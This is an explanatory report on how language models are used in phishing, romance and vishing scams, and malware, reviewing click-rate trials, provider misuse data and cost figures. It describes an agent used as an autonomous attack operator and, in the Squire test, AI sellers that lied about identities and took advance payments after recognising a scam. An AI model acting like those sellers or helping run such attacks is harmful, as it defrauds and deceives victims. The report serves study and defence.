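# Language models in phishing, social engineering and malicious code: documented uses and what studies have found

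## What are phishing, malware and penetration testing, and where does a language model come in?

Since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, criminals, state-backed hackers and security researchers have used language models to write deceptive messages, run scams, test networks and produce malicious code. A language model is a computer system trained on large amounts of text to write prose and code on request. A chatbot is a language model that people use through conversation. An agent is a language model that can use other software to carry out a series of steps itself.

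Most of these crimes are older than language models. Social engineering means deceiving people into giving access, information or money. Phishing is social engineering by message, usually to get a click, a password or a payment. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *phishing*, mentions "authentic-looking—but bogus—e-mails" as the usual means. Generic phishing sends one text to many people, while spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient, perhaps by naming a colleague or a recent order. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier by email to obtain a payment or data.

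Malware is software designed to harm a computer system or its users. The guide *Malware*, from the engineers' association IEEE, lists viruses, spyware and ransomware as types of malware. They differ in how they spread and what they do once installed, but all run without the owner's permission. Ransomware locks the victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them.

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *CHECK penetration testing* that testers use "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". A program that looks for weak passwords, for example, works the same way whether or not its user has permission. Security researchers call such tools and knowledge dual use. This makes it hard to get a language model to help testers but refuse thieves, since both may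 ask for the same thing in the same words.

### An attack, stage by stage

Brackwell Boilers, a firm invented for this example, has twelve staff and holds the names, addresses and bank details of 4,000 customers. The NCSC, in *Common cyber attacks* (2016), divides most attacks into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and "affect". The last stage covers everything an attacker does once inside and is easier to follow in three parts: moving through the network, taking data and demanding money.

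The attacker begins by researching Brackwell, without breaking into anything. The firm's website names its bookkeeper, and a social media post thanks the wholesaler that supplies its parts.

To get in, the attacker then sends the bookkeeper an email that appears to come from the wholesaler. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 56 studies of phishing text written by language models, breaks such a message into four parts: a false pretext (an unpaid invoice), a requested action (log in to view it), some pressure (deliveries stop tomorrow) and a means of taking the action (here, a link). The link opens a fake login page, and the bookkeeper types in a password. The attacker could also have got in without deceiving anybody, through a flaw in software that Brackwell had neglected to update. The NCSC calls any such opening a vulnerability, whether it lies in the software or in a person's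 mistake.

The bookkeeper's account gives access to the firm's email and invoices, but not its customer database. So the attacker moves through the network, looking for a way into a more powerful account, ideally an administrator's. Security specialists call this lateral movement. It takes judgement, because every network is different and a clumsy step may set off an alarm.

Once in the database, the attacker copies the customer records to a computer elsewhere and demands money. Traditionally, attackers lock the victim's files with ransomware before making the demand. But the NCSC and the National Crime Agency (NCA) explain in their 2023 paper, *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, that some groups now skip this step and only threaten to publish what they stole. Many victims learn of the intrusion only when they receive the demand.

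Real attacks are often less targeted. According to the NCSC and NCA, criminals gain most of their access opportunistically, collecting ways into many organisations at once and deciding afterwards which victims look likely to pay. Few victims pay. An attack can also fail at any stage. Even a perfect email won't get the attacker into Brackwell's database if the bookkeeper's account can't be used to reach it. A tool that makes one stage easier therefore doesn't make the whole attack easier by the same amount.

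Investigators who need a finer division than these stages use ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics (what they are trying to achieve at a given step) and techniques (how they do it). MITRE (2026), the American non-profit that maintains the catalogue, bases it on observations of real attacks. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Older reports list 14 tactics because MITRE split one in two in April 2026.

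### Adviser, author, operator

A language model can play any of three roles at any stage of the Brackwell story. An adviser answers the attacker's questions, an author writes a message or program for the attacker to use, and an operator is an agent that carries out the steps itself.

| Stage | Adviser | Author | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out about the target | Explains what public records exist on small firms | Writes a profile of the firm from pages the attacker supplies | Searches the web and compiles the profile |
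| Getting in | Explains how wholesalers usually word a reminder | Writes the email to the bookkeeper | Sends the email and answers the replies |
| Moving through the network | Explains an unfamiliar error message | Writes a program for the attacker to run | Runs commands, reads the results and picks the next step |
| Taking data | Explains what a type of file contains | Writes a program that copies files | Sorts through the files and copies the valuable ones |
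| Demanding money | Suggests what a firm of this size could pay | Writes the ransom note | Negotiates with the victim |

When a model acts as an adviser or an author, a person still has to understand its output well enough to use it and has to catch any errors. A model acting as an operator has to do that work too, so its ability to write a good phishing email implies little about its ability to break into a firm.

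*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives some idea of which stages of an attack attackers use language models for. The study covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 (69%) had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, which is part of preparing an attack. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move through a network.

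People who have access to an agent do not necessarily use it as an operator. Four in five of the accounts had used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, and most of them still wanted help with preparation. The clearest exception was an espionage group that ran the agent, in the words of Guru and colleagues, "not as an advisor, but as an autonomous operator". The group used 30 ATT&CK techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk. It differed from them because its agent linked the steps together and chose between them, which a count of techniques does not capture.

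### What attackers already had

The attack on Brackwell required no language model and less skill than one might think. In 2016 the NCSC already distinguished commodity tools, which anyone can find online and which are fairly simple to use, from bespoke tools, which specialists build for a particular purpose. Attackers generally try commodity tools first. Bespoke tools usually become commodity tools once someone discovers them in use, sometimes within a few days.

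Many of the commodity tools were made for defenders. In 2018 the cyber security authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States (CISA) published a joint warning, *Publicly Available Tools Seen in Cyber Incidents Worldwide*. They wrote that malicious tools were free and widely available to everyone from skilled penetration testers and hostile states to amateur criminals, and that even the most sophisticated groups used them.

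Criminals had also stopped doing everything themselves. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) trace this change from the hackers of the 1980s, who built their own tools and broke into systems one at a time. Later, a market grew up in tools, and because buyers found them hard to use, a second market grew up in helping them. Sellers then found it more profitable to rent out the tools and the help together. Since the 2000s, separate groups have specialised in separate steps of a crime, and most cybercrime runs on scripts, templates and code that somebody else made. Hughes and colleagues write that criminals rarely invent anything at the technical frontier but are good at adapting new classes of attack, which come mostly from universities, security companies and governments.

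A different criminal can carry out each part of a ransomware attack. Access brokers sell ways into organisations, and developers rent out the ransomware itself. Criminals also find new ways in by studying software companies' fixes for serious flaws to work out what the flaws were. The NCSC and NCA found that, in most cases, code for exploiting a flaw was widely available on criminal forums less than a week after the fix was released.

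Criminals have also been able to rent phishing tools. LabHost, which opened in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, offered subscribers fake pages imitating those of real banks, government bodies and companies. Its creator, Zak Coyne, gave them technical support through an encrypted messaging service. A British court jailed Coyne in 2025. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who created ‘one-stop shop for phishing’ jailed* (2025), LabHost enabled thousands of criminals to defraud at least one million victims in 91 countries, with losses of at least £100 million. Police Professional's *Law enforcement takes down fraud platform used by thousands of criminals worldwide* puts the price of a worldwide subscription at £200 to £300 a month and the service's total takings at just under £1 million, roughly 1% of the losses the Crown Prosecution Service reported.

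Later services worked in much the same way. Microsoft (2025) describes RaccoonO365, a subscription kit for stealing Microsoft passwords that let people with little technical skill enter up to 9,000 target addresses a day. The kit came with prewritten text for fraudulent emails, which is what a chatbot might seem most useful for producing. Its sellers began advertising an AI-powered extra only shortly before Microsoft seized their websites in September 2025. By then, Microsoft already considered RaccoonO365 the fastest-growing tool of its kind.

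A larger rival, Tycoon 2FA, cost $350 a month, according to CyberScoop. By mid-2025 it accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked, including more than 30 million emails in one month. Microsoft says in *Defending the gates* (2026) that Tycoon 2FA was dangerous because it combined convincing templates, realistic login pages and the live capture of passwords and login codes in a package simple enough for criminals with limited expertise. Subscribers rented whatever else they needed, such as mass mailing and hosting, from other services.

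A fair test of a language model therefore measures what it adds for a criminal who already has a $350 kit. The difference between what people achieve with a language model and what they achieve with the tools they had before is called uplift. Uplift may be small for generic phishing, because the text was never expensive. But the kits leave other work undone. The NCSC estimates that preparing an attack on one chosen organisation can take months, and Hughes and colleagues argue that dull administration, such as handling customers and turning stolen goods into cash, keeps many criminal businesses small. A model is more likely to make a difference in writing tailored messages, holding long conversations with victims and making decisions inside an unfamiliar network, all of which used to need a person's time.

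### Kinds of evidence

Researchers run controlled experiments to find out whether a model changes an outcome. They might send test emails written by people to one randomly chosen group of employees and emails written by a model to another, then compare the click rates (the share of recipients who click the link). Or they might give two random groups the same hacking task and let only one use a model. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the use of the model. The main weakness of these experiments is realism, since the participants may be students and the researchers may have arranged for the emails to pass the spam filter. The result applies to a particular model, which may be obsolete a year later. There are also fewer such experiments than the size of the literature suggests. Most of the 56 studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed concern how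 to produce or detect phishing text, not how people respond to it.

Studies of real email and criminal forums avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but they give less certainty about causes. Chen and colleagues quote an industry estimate that 82.6% of analysed phishing emails showed signs of AI use. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how the signs were detected, and it doesn't measure whether the emails fooled anyone who would not have fallen for a template. Forums show what criminals discuss, buy and complain about. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from over 15 years, and found plenty of interest in language models but little disruption of the criminal economy so far. They studied the ordinary underground, not state hackers or serious organised crime groups, and people on forums may boast or keep their best methods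 to themselves.

Provider reports, in which an AI company describes misuse it found on its own service, give the most direct view of what attackers do, because the company can see their requests. These reports don't cover misuse of a rival's product or of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The company also chooses what to publish. The 832 accounts in the Anthropic study are a subset of those the company banned, and Guru and colleagues picked them because there was enough detail to classify their techniques.

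Trends in such data need particular care. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but the company says better detection may explain part of the rise. The rating measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack would succeed, and an account can score highly without any known victim.

Tests of models alone don't involve criminals. Researchers give an agent a practice network, or a set of programs with known flaws, and record how far it gets. They can easily repeat the test with each new model, which makes this the best way to follow progress. A success shows that someone with the same model, budget and equipment could do the same to a real target, provided that it resembles the practice one. Many practice networks, however, have no defenders watching them. A failure is weaker evidence, because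 a newer model or better surrounding software may succeed.

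## Do phishing emails written by language models fool more people?

Judging by the trials so far, language models write generic phishing emails about as well as people do. Emails that models tailor to the recipient get more clicks than generic ones. But in the largest trial to make the comparison, an expert who tailored emails by hand got more than twice as many clicks per email as the models did. The models' main advantage is that they can tailor an email for a few cents.

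In most of the trials, a unique link in each test email records who clicks. Because the emails have to deceive people, the researchers usually work with an ethics board or within an employer's regular security training. Click rates vary widely between trials for reasons unrelated to language models. For example, volunteers who signed up to receive emails click far more often than employees whose security team has just warned them. The useful comparisons are therefore between groups in the same trial.

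### Early trials

Phishing emails by the first models fooled fewer people than emails written by humans. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which emails by people deceived more participants than emails by GPT-3, a model from 2020. In 2023 Fredrik Heiding and colleagues got a similar result with the newer GPT-4 and 112 participants. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues) reports click rates in that trial of up to 44% for GPT-4's emails and up to 79% for emails by people who used psychological manipulation techniques.

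Heiding then ran a second trial with newer models. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, published in 2026, recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists for what they called a study of targeted marketing emails. They divided the volunteers at random into four groups:

| Group | What each person received | Click rate |
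|---|---|---|
| Control | An adapted spam email about a research workshop | 12% |
| Experts | An email by people who specialise in phishing | 54% |
| Automated | An email by a system that used language models to research the person online and write to them | 54% |
| Automated with human help | An email by the same system, which the researchers checked and sometimes corrected | 56% |

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the automated emails performed on par with the experts'. That may be true, but groups of about 25 people are too small to show it. The standard error of a click rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of people. For a rate of 54% among 25 people, that is about 10 percentage points, so the 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly 34% to 74%. The gap between two such groups is even more uncertain. If the measured gap is zero,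 the true gap could plausibly be up to 28 points in either direction. The trial does show that the automated emails drew more clicks than the spam email, because a gap of 42 points is too large to be luck.

The comparison with experts also can't separate the effect of who wrote the email from the effect of tailoring it to the reader. Everyone in the expert group received the same email, an offer to join a research project broad enough to suit people from many fields, while the automated system wrote a different email for each person.

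In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link accidentally covered the whole rest of the message instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients (73%) clicked, compared with five of the other 13 (38%). Chance could easily explain the difference, but the experts' 54% click rate is based on only these 24 people.

The volunteers had stated their university and field when they signed up, which made it easier for the automated system to find the right person online. The system compiled an accurate and useful profile for 88% of them and profiled the wrong person for 4%.

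Even so, the models had clearly improved. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of the automated emails needed no changes and another 25% needed only minor rewording. In the 2023 trial, only a quarter of the emails had needed no changes, and the rest had needed substantial revision. The researchers graded the emails themselves, but the change is large. It also explains why human help made no visible difference in the second trial, since most corrections changed only one or a few words.

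### One email for everybody

Larger trials have tested generic emails. Bethany and colleagues sent emails to 9,129 employees of a large public university, including student workers. They gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same instructions for writing three emails. In one, a supervisor asked for information about professional development. Another invited people to reserve glasses for a coming solar eclipse, and the third offered a remote job. All appeared to come from inside the university, as they would if an attacker had taken over somebody's account.

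| Pretext | Click rate, professional's email | Click rate, GPT-4's email |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Eclipse glasses | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% |

Click rates depended much more on the pretext than on the author, which made little difference. Employees were more than four times as likely to click on the supervisor's request as on the job offer, whoever had written it. GPT-4's emails drew clearly more clicks only when the pretext was eclipse glasses. Bethany and colleagues also mark GPT-4's overall lead of 1.2 points as statistically significant, but a conventional two-sided test on the same numbers gives a 7% chance of a gap at least that large if there is no real difference.

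Even the eclipse result covers only one pair of emails. About 3,000 people received one of the two, which is enough to establish that GPT-4's was better, but more recipients wouldn't show whether GPT-4 would win again with another pretext. The researchers had also edited the professional's drafts to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation. This made the test of wording fair, but it removed other choices that a skilled writer might have made better or worse than GPT-4.

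Two other large trials found that models could write phishing emails at least as effective as people's. *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary phishing, QR-code phishing and model-written phishing on employees of three organisations. According to Czybik and colleagues, that study had 36,699 participants and found click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies, with the model's emails outperforming traditional ones in some cases. They also describe a 2025 master's thesis by Nathan Sniegowski of Marquette University, with 23,743 participants, which found that models with additional training often produced more credible-looking emails. Neither study tailored its emails to individuals.

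### Tailoring the email

Czybik and colleagues designed a trial to separate the effect of who wrote an email from the effect of personalising it, and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The trial covered 7,741 staff email addresses at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The researchers searched the web for each address and found public information connected with 4,010 of them. They could send only generic emails to the other 3,731.

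Of the 4,010 people with public information, 3,310 were to receive an email tailored to them by language models. These small open-weight models, which ran on a single graphics processor, summarised what the search had found, chose a plausible sender from a list and wrote the message. Another 100 people, chosen at random, received an email written by a senior researcher with expertise in phishing. The researcher had the same information and list of senders as the models, and had five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write. The remaining 600, also chosen at random, received a generic email for comparison.

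Of the two generic emails, the one written by a person was a password-reset message adapted from the university's earlier security training. The other was an invitation to a staff survey, which the researchers picked from three that GPT-4o had written. The table shows clicks as a share of the emails that arrived.

| Author | Generic, all recipients | Generic, recipients with public information | Personalised |
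|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.1% (79 of 1,918) | 4.9% (14 of 283) | 24.2% (24 of 99) |
| Language model | 3.7% (65 of 1,735) | 6.8% (18 of 264) | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) |

Each column of the table shows one type of email, and each row shows one kind of writer. Among all recipients, 3.7% clicked in the model's generic email and 4.1% in the person's, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the model's fluency doesn't explain why people clicked. In both rows, personalised emails did better than generic ones. The gain therefore comes from fitting the email to the reader, and an expert who personalised emails gained much more than the models did. The expert's rate is uncertain because it comes from only 99 emails, but its 95% interval of about 16% to 33% is well above the models' 10.4%.

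The size of the gain needs some care. Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation by language models "almost triples" the click rate, and put the figure at 2.74-fold. That is the click rate for all the personalised emails (354 of 3,276, or 10.8%) divided by the rate for all the generic ones (144 of 3,653, or 3.9%). It therefore includes the 24 clicks on the expert's emails. Without them the gain is 2.6-fold. (The paper's headline rate for the models, 10.0%, is slightly lower than the one in the table because it counts every email sent, including those that never arrived.)

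A bigger problem is that the two kinds of email went to different people. Most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information about them, who clicked on only 3.6% of them. These staff may differ from their colleagues in other ways. For instance, more of the emails sent to them failed to arrive, and some of the accounts that received one may have been inactive.

The fair comparison is with the 600 people who had public information available but received a generic email. They clicked on 32 of the 547 emails that arrived, or 5.9%. The models' personalisation raised the click rate about 1.8-fold over that, though with only 32 clicks the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.25 to 2.5. Compared with the model's own generic email (18 clicks out of 264), the increase was 1.5-fold, and chance can't quite be ruled out.

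Personal details may not account for all of the gain either. The generic emails were about a password and a survey, whereas the personalised ones were mostly about conferences, seminars and collaborations, and a model chose their senders to suit the recipient. Bethany and colleagues found that changing the pretext alone can quadruple the click rate. To isolate the effect of the details, researchers would have to send the same conference invitation with and without them. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, since choosing a suitable pretext is part of tailoring an email.

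More information about a person did not make the models' emails more effective. Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients into three groups by the length of the profiles the models had produced. The click rate on personalised emails was 12.7% for the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for the longest. People with the longest profiles did not seem to be more careful in general, since they clicked on generic emails about as often as the others (5.5%, against 5.5% and 6.6%). For them, personalisation raised the click rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

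Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models, when given a long profile, paraphrased it and included fewer of the concrete facts that make an email feel personal. Their measurements support this only weakly. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% in a shorter one, which seems too small a difference to halve the click rate.

### What a click costs

In 2023 Julian Hazell had already used a model to write tailored emails to more than 600 British members of parliament, at a few cents an email, but he never sent them. Czybik and colleagues were able to compare the cost with actual clicks.

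The researchers spent $20 on web searches and estimate that renting the graphics processor for 50.5 hours, at $2 an hour, would cost about $100. The total is about $120 for 4,010 emails, or 3 cents each. The paper's introduction gives a different total of $150 for 3,310 recipients, or about 4.5 cents each. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument, because each email costs very little either way.

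Suppose an attacker wants to reach 1,000 people, everyone behaves as the Braunschweig staff with public information did, and a person needs ten minutes to research and write each tailored email. The expert in Braunschweig took seven minutes, while Heiding and colleagues needed 34 to match the depth of their automated system. Heiding and colleagues use two hourly wages in their calculations, the US average of $34.55 and the global average of $2.25.

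| Emails to 1,000 people | Clicks | Cost of writing | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 59 | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Tailored by a model, at $0.03 each | 104 | $30 | $0.29 |
| Tailored by a person on $2.25 an hour | 242 | $375 | $1.55 |
| Tailored by a person on $34.55 an hour | 242 | $5,758 | $23.79 |

On these figures, a click costs about five times as much when a poorly paid person tailors the email as when a model does, and about 80 times as much when the person earns the average US wage. But generic email is still the cheapest way to get a click, so a scammer with millions of addresses may do better to send more of it than to tailor any. Tailoring is worth the money when the attacker can't add more recipients, such as when trying to get into one particular organisation. In that case, the $30 buys 45 extra clicks from the same 1,000 people, at 67 cents each.

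An attacker with a single target, such as the bookkeeper at Brackwell Boilers, saves little money by using a model. Ten minutes of a person's time costs less than $6 even at the US wage, and the email that person writes is more likely to work. The models matter most to attackers who want to reach hundreds or thousands of specific people and could not have afforded to pay someone to write to each one.

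Whether 29 cents is a good price for a click depends on how often a click leads to a loss, and Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimates of that. Instead they used figures from online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry. Multiplying those rates by $136, an industry estimate of what a successful phishing attack earns, makes a click worth between 82 cents and $10.74. Anywhere in that range, the model's emails would cover their cost, while the well-paid person's would not.

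Heiding and colleagues' widely quoted conclusion that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends on the same borrowed figures. They estimate that building an automated system takes 260 hours of work and costs about $16,000. To recover that sum, they calculate, an attacker would have to target between 2,800 and 46,000 people, depending on how often clicks turn into money.

### Which details persuade

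Trials with real inboxes seldom record why people clicked. Heiding and colleagues asked their volunteers afterwards, and about 40% of those who answered in the two automated groups said that personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 180 working adults in the United States. Each participant supplied a job title, a list of responsibilities, the first name of a colleague and a description of a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote emails using increasing amounts of this information, and the participants, who knew the emails were simulated phishing, chose what they would do with each one.

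| Information in the email | Share who said they would click |
|---|---|
| Workplace only | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 36.3% |
| Also a colleague and a shared project | 43.0% |

Only the last row differs clearly from the first. Emails in which a named sender mentioned the participant's colleague did best, at 47.3%, but the model chose the sender, so something else about those emails may have helped. Among participants who would not have clicked, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of personalisation to 28% at the highest, while the share who would just have deleted it rose. Fewer reports are a problem for security teams, which rely on them to warn other staff.

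Wrong details made some participants doubt the emails. One rejected an email about lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans", and others objected to departments that their employer didn't have. The model made these mistakes even though it started from correct facts, which the participants had supplied themselves. An attacker who relies on web searches will start with some false ones. This may partly explain why long profiles helped so little in Braunschweig, since they give a model more opportunities to mention something false or irrelevant.

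A survey also can't establish how many people would click in real life. Unlike survey participants, people reading their inbox are neither told that the next eight messages are fake nor asked to study them. The differences between the levels in Francia and colleagues' study are more informative than the percentages themselves.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) compared model-written emails with phishing emails that criminals had sent. The researchers had several models write emails tailored to the public Instagram posts of 200 people. They didn't send the emails to those people, but asked 70 volunteers to rate how suspicious emails seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Each volunteer saw some ordinary emails and a selection of either the models' emails or the real phishing. The models' emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing 4.44. The volunteers who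 saw the models' emails rated them slightly less suspicious than the ordinary ones, which averaged 3.11.

This is a large gap, but it probably exaggerates how much the models add. The real phishing emails came from a database of reported attacks, which would leave out the most convincing ones because nobody noticed them. The volunteers also weren't the people whose posts the models had used, so they could tell that an email looked personal but not whether its details were right. The ordinary emails came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and may have looked odd to people in the 2020s.

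### From a click to a break-in

A click alone rarely gives an attacker what they want. Bethany and colleagues also found that 463 of the 1,052 people who clicked (44%) went on to enter information on the linked page. The proportion was almost the same whether GPT-4 or the professional had written the email, but it varied with the pretext. Half of those who clicked on the supervisor's request entered information, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who clicked on the job offer. Click rates therefore overstate how well the weaker pretexts work, because those pretexts attract people who are merely curious.

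The trials by Czybik et al. and Heiding et al. counted only clicks, so they can't show whether tailored emails lead to more stolen passwords or money. Someone who trusts an email because it mentions their research may also trust the page it links to, or the page may make them suspicious. Even a stolen password may be useless, for instance if the account requires a second proof of identity.

Spam filters can stop a phishing email before anyone reads it, but both university trials bypassed them. Bethany and colleagues did so because they were imitating messages from a colleague's account. In Braunschweig, the researchers had the spam filter let their server through. This exemption is a limited concern, because when they ran 3,949 of the emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged only one. Heiding and colleagues sent their emails through ordinary filters, which blocked none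 of the automated emails but did block several of the spam emails that the researchers first tried for the control group.

However, a real campaign of thousands of emails leaves patterns that filters can learn. Czybik and colleagues point out that reusing sender names would have made their own emails detectable. Language models may also help with filtering. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to rate 381 emails, and it flagged 97% of the phishing with no false alarms. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would make a filter unusable in an office.

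The models in these trials are old. They include GPT-4 from 2023, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, and, in Braunschweig, open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), which was small even at the time. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced noticeably better profiles than the open-weight models had. They also warned all staff about a week before sending the first emails, which probably lowered every click rate in the trial. For both reasons, they regard 10% as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

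The paper treats the expert's 24.2% as an upper bound for better models, which is harder to justify. One researcher achieved that figure by spending seven minutes per person. A model that reads everything public about someone and picks out the one detail that matters could well exceed it. A newer model has less room to improve on a generic email, because the pretext of such an email matters much more than its wording.

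## Can language models run scams by chat, phone or fake website?

Language models can do most of the talking in a scam. Scammers have used them to chat with thousands of people at once, and in one small trial participants trusted a model more than a human partner. But humans still make the video calls, move the money and usually take over when a victim is about to lose a large sum. Nobody knows how well a model would persuade victims at that final stage, because researchers can't ethically scam people out of their savings and have to test something harmless instead.

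### Why conversation is expensive

A phishing email only has to persuade its reader once, but a romance-baiting scam depends on trust built over many messages. The scammer spends weeks or months befriending or courting someone by text message, then steers them to a fake investment website. The site displays invented profits, and often pays out a little at first, to draw in larger sums. The victim invests because someone who has written every day, and remembers details of their life, seems to be making money from cryptocurrency.

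A scam that involves weeks of contact with the victim takes far more labour than a phishing email. A scammer who spends 15 minutes a day on one victim for eight weeks spends 14 hours in total. At the global average wage that Heiding and colleagues used, $2.25 an hour, that time costs $31.50, or 84 times as much as ten minutes spent tailoring a phishing email. Scammers also spend some of their hours on people who never pay.

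Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia keep costs down by using forced labour. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders, most of them low-level scammers who had survived trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and built their trust, working largely from scripts. They then had to hand each victim to senior staff, who ran the fake investment. The remaining 13% did this work and handled management, technology and money laundering.

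A model could take over much of what the 87% do. It writes fluently in the victim's language, its replies stay patient, and it can talk to as many victims as the scammer can afford. These abilities are much less useful for recruiting accomplices or laundering the proceeds.

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 reported using ChatGPT in daily operations. Workers mainly used it to polish and translate messages or to draft replies, which they pasted into the chat. Some syndicates were testing whether a model could help one worker keep up several conversations at once. None of the insiders described a model handling the whole trust-building stage alone. They said the main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

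### A week of chatting

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could build trust by itself. For seven days, 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the other was someone from the university with six hours' training in scammers' methods. The volunteers thought both were people. Both partners followed the same general plan, kept the conversation platonic, and on the last day asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

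The volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model. They also rated it higher than the human on trust questionnaires, by a margin that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007). When the partners recommended their apps, 46% of the volunteers installed the model's and 18% the human's.

The result for the apps is weaker than it looks, because only about ten people followed the model's suggestion and four followed the human's. Everyone dealt with both partners, so the strength of the evidence also depends on how many people followed both suggestions. If all four who followed the human's suggestion also followed the model's, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With no overlap, the figure would be 18%. The two partners also recommended different apps, one for productivity and one with puzzles, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app.

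The human partners may also have been easy to beat. They chatted as part of their ordinary work and, unlike real scammers, had not practised for months and were not driven by threats. The volunteers had agreed to chat every day, whereas many of a scammer's targets soon stop replying. The trial is therefore better evidence about keeping a willing person's trust than about getting a stranger's attention.

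Some volunteers briefly suspected that the model wasn't human, but nearly all of them dismissed the suspicion. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been a model, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The result also suggests that the chats contained clues that people missed because they had no reason to look for them.

Automatic filters also do badly at this stage, because a friendly chat contains little to object to. The researchers generated 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran them through moderation tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The tools flagged a few, all for innocent remarks. By contrast, Meta's tool flagged 98% of simulated tax scams, which rely on urgency and threats.

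### Will a model take the money?

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tests a scam small enough for a model to carry out alone. A seller offers free patio furniture online, asks for a $70 delivery fee, or half of it, in advance, and never delivers. Squire had ten current models play the seller in 120 conversations each. The same model also played the buyer, whose personality ranged from credulous to guarded.

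In 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), the buyer paid in advance, typically by the third exchange. The models differed widely, as these seven show:

| Seller | Buyer paid in advance | Seller refused or warned the buyer | Seller agreed to payment on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 13 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 0 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 0 | 41 |
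| Muse Spark | 58 | 55 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 7 | 88 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

In most of the remaining conversations, the buyer decided not to buy. Refusals alone would be a poor guide to these models' behaviour, because Opus hardly ever refused but usually protected the buyer by changing the terms of the sale.

Guarded buyers, who wanted to know who they were dealing with, paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller played along. Some sellers overcame these buyers' doubts by inventing a name or phone number. In 133 conversations, a seller identified the arrangement as a possible scam and still took the money.

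The 61% figure can't be applied to people, because the buyers were models told to want the furniture and given a list of what would persuade them to pay. It also doesn't cleanly measure willingness to commit fraud. The seller's instructions never said that the furniture didn't exist, so a model could have taken the job for a pushy but honest sale.

The cost figures are more informative. Running both sides of all the conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment, compared with a $35 fee. A romance scam would cost more because it needs many more messages. Squire points out that a working scam also needs a marketplace account that moderators don't delete and a way to move the money.

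### Phone calls

Phone scams, or vishing ("voice phishing"), have traditionally needed a human caller for every victim. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) replaced the caller with a language model connected to speech software. They recruited 240 people online to play employees with access to sensitive information at an invented company, then used the system to phone them and try to extract it.

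Overall, 52% of participants gave the information away. The researchers had divided them into four groups with increasingly explicit warnings about such calls. The information was disclosed by 77% of those given no warning, compared with 33% of those given the strongest warning. A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how wary the participants were.

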